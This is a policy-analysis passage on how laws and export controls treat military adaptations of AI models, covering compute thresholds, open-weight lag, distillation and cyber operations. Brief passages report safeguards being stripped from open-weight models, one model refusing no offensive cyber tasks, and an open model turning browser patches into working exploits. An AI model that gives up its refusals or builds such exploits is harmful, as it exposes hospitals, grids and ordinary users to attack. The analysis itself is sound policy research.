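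In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the EU's legislators also call public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. This reason is convincing for a targeting system but weaker for a chatbot that drafts personnel reports. The law of armed conflict limits whom soldiers may attack and how, and it requires many countries to review new weapons before using them. But it does not require a chatbot's developer to document the training data or report malfunctions.

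Enforcement is another weakness. Constantino and van der Linden point out that when countries at war break humanitarian law, any enforcement usually comes years later, too late to help the people harmed.

National laws may fill some of the gap. The Dutch law on intelligence services already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, so Constantino and van der Linden acknowledge that the AI Act might add little there. They are more worried about countries whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices.

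A law can still require documentation when secrecy is a good reason to keep it from the public. The Illinois bill, for example, gives independent auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer require them to read on site and forbid notes or copies.

Dual use complicates any exclusion based on purpose. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, calls the boundaries of these exclusions porous, but mainly worries about the burden on the military. Rules for general-purpose AI could limit which models a military can buy, even if its own uses are exempt. A public register of models might also help an enemy identify the base models that a military's tools depend on. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defense customers, sponsored the paper.

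Civil liberties groups worry that governments will describe ordinary policing or border control as national security. EU countries' laws do not share a definition of the term. The Court of Justice distinguishes a serious threat to the state that is present or foreseeable from the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. Terrorism can fall into either category. A developer cannot know in advance which kind of threat its product will be used against, and intelligence agencies increasingly work with the police. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over the Pegasus spyware as a warning of how broadly governments may invoke national security.

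### A model for an army, then for the police

Suppose a contractor downloads Qwen3-8B and fine-tunes it on an army's unclassified field reports, using as much computing power as SALUTE did. The tool compares reports and flags those that seem unreliable. Two years later, the contractor sells the same tool to a police force, which uses it to judge whether witness statements are reliable.

**European Union.** The AI Act does not apply to the tool while only the army has it, under Article 2(3). The contractor also does not count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, because it has used far less than a third of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B.

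The sale to the police brings the tool under the AI Act, which lists judging the reliability of evidence for the police as a high-risk use. The contractor would have to manage risks, document the tool, design it for human oversight and give it a CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. It would also need records about data it had collected two years earlier for a different customer. Releasing the tool under an open-source license would not remove these duties, because the exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

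The army can keep using its copy for defense. If the buyer were a counterterrorism unit instead of an ordinary police force, it might claim that its use was exclusively for national security, which would start the dispute over definitions.

Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to need at least two types of system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not. She doubts that a separate system for national security would be profitable, so the exclusion may matter less in practice than it seems. That argument is weaker for military derivatives, because fine-tuning is cheap enough for a contractor to train one version for the army and another for the police. Testing and documenting the police version would probably cost much more.

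**South Korea.** If the decree covers the army's tool, the AI Basic Act does not apply to it until the contractor sells it to the police. The contractor's duties then depend on how the police use it. According to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the law's list of "high-impact" uses includes analyzing faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests. A tool that only reads witness statements does not clearly belong on that list.

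The contractor would probably have to tell the police that the product uses generative AI and label its output. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to give notice at 30 million won, about $21,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not normally impose fines.

The contractor should have no duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws, because it has not trained a frontier model. Selling a small model to the police does not create new duties under any of them.

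The sale would matter more if the seller were a large frontier developer and the model were above the threshold. The seller's assessment of catastrophic risk could then leave out the Pentagon's lawful use of the model, but it could not leave out use by a city's police.

The Council of Europe convention binds the countries that ratify it, so the contractor's duties would come from national law. The army's use falls outside the convention. The police force is a public authority, so a country that has ratified the convention must make sure that police use of the tool respects human rights.

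### What would happen if lawmakers repealed the exclusions?

Even if lawmakers repealed the military exclusions, most military derivatives would still fall below the compute thresholds. SALUTE's training used far too little compute for its developers to count as providers in the EU or frontier developers in California, so they would gain no duties that depend on training compute.

South Korea's law would not cover Salute-LLM either, although a Korean team made it. Shin & Kim explain that the law's safety duties for large models apply only if the AI used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread effect on fundamental rights. Even if the count includes Alibaba's pretraining, Salute-LLM used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 60 times below the threshold. A derivative of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 would be about 17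 times below it.

Repealing the military exclusions would have more effect on rules that depend on how a system is used. In the EU, repeal could extend the high-risk rules to a tool that ranks soldiers for promotion, because promotion decisions are on the high-risk list. But the list has no category for choosing targets or planning attacks, so lawmakers would have to add one to cover the most dangerous military uses.

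In US states, repeal would mainly affect the developers of the largest models, who would have to include lawful federal uses in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It would not affect a Claude Gov model built on one of the Claude models below the 10^26 threshold.

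## Does control of frontier training still limit what military derivatives can do?

According to the ceiling argument, a derivative can never be much more capable than its base model. Adapting a model takes less than a thousandth of the computing used to pretrain it, and so little training mostly draws out what the base model can already do or redirects it toward military subjects. Whoever controls the strongest base models therefore limits what anyone else can make by adapting a model. If the argument is right, it would matter less that compute thresholds miss military derivatives.

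The argument that control of frontier training limits military derivatives doesn't hold for facts, which training on defense text can add, as the French experiment showed. It is stronger for general abilities such as reasoning and programming, and for planning, where small models fell far behind large ones in WARBENCH.

### Can further training raise the ceiling?

Reinforcement learning is the method most likely to give a model abilities its base model lacks, because the model learns from its own successful attempts as well as from supplied examples. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing how open models performed on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning.

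They used a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and gets credit if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. The training had made correct solutions more frequent, but the base models could already find nearly all the solutions that the trained models found, along with some that the trained models no longer found.

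That supports the ceiling argument in theory more than in practice. Suppose a base model solves a planning problem in 0.5 percent of its attempts and the trained model solves it in half. Over 1,000 attempts, both will almost certainly succeed at least once (99.3 percent for the base model). But a staff officer can't pick a good plan out of hundreds of bad ones, so only the trained model is useful. Cyber operations are different because a team could run the base model 1,000 times, test each exploit on a copy of the target, and keep whatever worked.

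In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disputed the finding itself, arguing that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did worse than it when both were allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

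Both results can be right if the ceiling depends on how much compute an adapter uses and which tasks it trains the model on. The ProRL run took about 16,000 hours on H100 chips, nearly 100 times SALUTE's chip-hours, for a model about a fifth the size. It also needed a very large set of problems whose answers a program could score. A military can build such a set for code and perhaps for scheduling supplies. Scoring plans for a river crossing against a thinking enemy would require a simulator the military trusts.

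Tools and longer reasoning improve a model's results without any training. They help strong base models too, so weaker models may improve without catching up. In WARBENCH, longer reasoning helped the small Qwen3.5-4B only a little.

### Control over training, weights and access

A government or company can control who trains a frontier model, who gets its weights or who can use it, but the ceiling argument does not distinguish between these kinds of control.

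| Control over | How governments and companies exercise it | How others get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limits on exports of advanced chips | More efficient training, domestic chips, chips rented abroad |
| Weights | Keeping them on the developer's own servers | Theft, or a rival that publishes a similar model |
| Access | Contracts, account checks, limited releases | Disguised accounts, training on the model's outputs |

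American companies train the strongest models, but this gives Washington no control over weights that Chinese companies publish.

US export policy has moved away from controlling weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for certain model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule also tightened chip controls. The US government is therefore mainly trying to limit who can train models, and it leaves the protection of closed weights largely to the companies that hold them.

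When a developer restricts access to a model, some agencies of a government may have it while others do not. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model, but that CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian government networks, did not.

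### How many months does a lead last?

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, both do this with scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

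Two groups have looked at cyber abilities separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the result from its cyber index, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis scores, with GLM-5.2 as the best open model | 3.4 months |
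| Index of general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK government cyber tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, and the benchmark's questions may end up in the training data. Military tasks are more like private benchmarks, because the model will not have seen the questions. An open-weight model that looks three months behind the frontier on public benchmarks could therefore be further behind on a staff's actual work.

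The lag also fluctuates as new models come out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds its narrowest gap a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

These figures leave out two further delays. They count from the closed model's release, so they miss any time its developer spends using it privately or sharing it with only a few agencies. They also describe the largest open-weight models, which need a server. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* has a more relevant figure for a laptop or a vehicle. It found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

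A military also needs time to adapt, test and approve a model. The Pentagon needed about half a year to replace Claude on its classified networks, longer than most of the lags in the table. An army that can field a downloaded model in a month could use a newer generation than a richer opponent that has access to better models but takes a year to approve them.

### What a falling price changes

Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task costs about half as much after three months and 28 percent as much after six. The rate varies a great deal between tasks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

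Lower prices mainly relieve the shortage of chips for running models. Agentic work by every GenAI.mil user would cost $2.1 billion a year by the earlier estimate, but about $160 million after one year of price declines at Epoch AI's average rate.

Running a weaker model many times can also make up for its lower success rate if attempts are cheap and a program can check the results. If a frontier model solves a task half the time, five attempts give it a better than 95 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 needs 59 attempts for the same chance, about 12 times as many. A year of price declines would roughly cover the cost of the extra attempts. Lower prices would not help with a task the weaker model can never solve, and they would also let the holder of the frontier model buy more attempts.

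### Distillation shortens the delay

Distillation avoids the limit that Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. In their tests, a model distilled from a stronger teacher solved problems that its base model did not solve even with many attempts. How capable a distilled model can become therefore depends partly on the teacher, which may belong to someone else. Institutions linked to the PLA have distilled American models mainly for narrow tasks, but Chinese companies that distill them for general ability may pass the benefit on to every military that downloads the resulting models.

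The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI after American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

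This evidence is thin because it rests on an anonymous source, and a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame its rivals. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, better engineering made up for some of the lost help.

### What the chip rule could do

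A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes a loophole in the chip export controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries without importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says the rule is meant to stop remote computing from undermining its existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips for a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that exporters also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly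 reports. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

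2,250 × 16 = 36,000

The limit therefore comes to about 333 B200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could repeat all of SALUTE's training in half an hour, so the rule does not stop an ordinary military adaptation. They could also pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to training and serving the newest models, so it could affect the PLA indirectly, by limiting the Chinese companies whose weights the PLA downloads.

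Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' sources. If a new open-weight model is three months behind the frontier at release and nothing replaces it for six months, it will end up nine months behind, with an average lag of six months. With a year between releases, the maximum lag rises to 15 months and the average to nine. Releases by other companies in between would reduce both figures. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) similarly warns of a gap of up to nine months.

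How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on the licenses Washington grants. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already loosened another control, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule's counting method may also leave a gap, because it adds up computing within one data center or a group of linked ones. A developer might rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places, which would suit fine-tuning and producing synthetic data better than one huge pretraining run.

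### Different countries face different limits

The US military can get frontier models directly from their developers, so its main limit is contractual, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was shocked by how much it relied on Anthropic. He promised in Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026) that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model".

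US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, is building systems that can switch between models from any supplier or country, according to its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny. He told Axios that operators might want to use an open-source Chinese model. The command has access to American frontier models, so it probably does not expect the strongest general model to be best at every job.

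That flexibility could conflict with a proposal by two House committee chairs to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier and the best Chinese one about three. Under such a ban, a contractor that needs weights it can retrain on an isolated network would have to accept the American model's longer lag or negotiate for a closed developer's weights.

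American allies have less certain access. They can buy from American companies if both the company and Washington agree, or download what anyone else can, as SALUTE's South Korean developers did. France has Mistral, but most countries have no comparable developer.

China has its own developers, so its military doesn't need an American company's consent. The PLA might also get domestic models before their public release, much as the Pentagon can, though in the public record it mostly asks for models that anyone can download. Brazil, Iran or an armed group can download the same weights on the same day as China. These forces differ more in the chips they have for running the models. A force with only laptops faces a lag closer to a year than to three months, however quickly it downloads a new release.

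### Which tasks does a delay of months affect?

Most staff work only has to meet a fixed standard. Once a model can summarize a maintenance report accurately enough, a better model adds little, and an enemy's better model does not make the summary worse. Translation, searching doctrine and drafting routine orders are similar. A six-month delay in getting a capable model therefore postpones these uses but makes no difference afterwards.

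Planning is partly a contest between two sides, so a stronger model could help one side notice an option or a danger that the other misses. But orders also depend on intelligence, logistics and commanders' judgment, and no public study has measured how much a somewhat better model improves a real plan. Epoch AI compares the average four-month lag to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That improvement is noticeable, but it would not obviously decide a campaign.

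Cyber operations are the strongest example of why a lead of a few months matters. Attackers and defenders look for flaws in the same software, and a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the defender has fixed it. A country that gets the strongest model six months early can search its own systems first. It can also quietly collect flaws in an opponent's systems that the opponent's weaker models have not found.

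American officials have tried to use this head start for defense. In June 2026 Michael said that companies whose models could serve as weapons could give the government 30 days to examine them, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). Officials could then look for weaknesses in places such as power grids and hospitals. Thirty days is a short time to fix what they find, since the country's systems are, as Michael described them in remarks reported by Breaking Defense, a patchwork of often antiquated software.

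A head start also loses much of its value if defenders install fixes slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The developers had published each fix in the browser's code but had not yet shipped it to users. The attacker didn't need a frontier model to discover the flaws, because the fixes showed where they were.

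Open-weight models also present attackers with fewer safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a safety evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker with an ordinary account on a stronger closed model has to get past its refusals and risks being noticed by the developer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run and that AISI expects the narrowing gap to leave defenders less time to prepare.

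Officials expect any one model's lead to be short. Michael called Mythos "just slightly ahead" in May and predicted that rival companies would match it within a year or so. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, expected something better within six months. Both had reason to play down a model made by a company the Pentagon had excluded, and both were talking mainly about American competitors, but their estimates are close to the measured lags.

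### Can a temporary lead be a lasting limit?

Those who think control of frontier training still matters can point out that by the time open-weight models match last spring's best closed models, the closed developers have built better ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls this "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In a contest such as cyber operations, being permanently six months behind could mean losing repeatedly. Tighter limits on chips and distillation could lengthen the delay, and unreleased models may make the real gap larger than the gap between released models. Fine-tuning would not close the gap, because the side with the better base model can fine-tune too.

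The opposing case is that if a certain level of ability is enough for a military task, such as translating intercepted messages or attacking a hospital network that still runs old software, staying ahead in frontier training cannot prevent that use for long. An open-weight model reaches the necessary level within months, its price keeps falling, and its owner can remove any safeguards. Export controls can delay future models but cannot withdraw those already released.

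The opposing case is stronger on whether frontier control can keep dangerous abilities away from others. The first case is stronger on military advantage, but only for a force that deploys new models faster than its rivals catch up. In both cases, the months of delay help only if someone uses them. For example, Firefox users who have not received an update gain little protection from the attacker's model being half a year behind the frontier.
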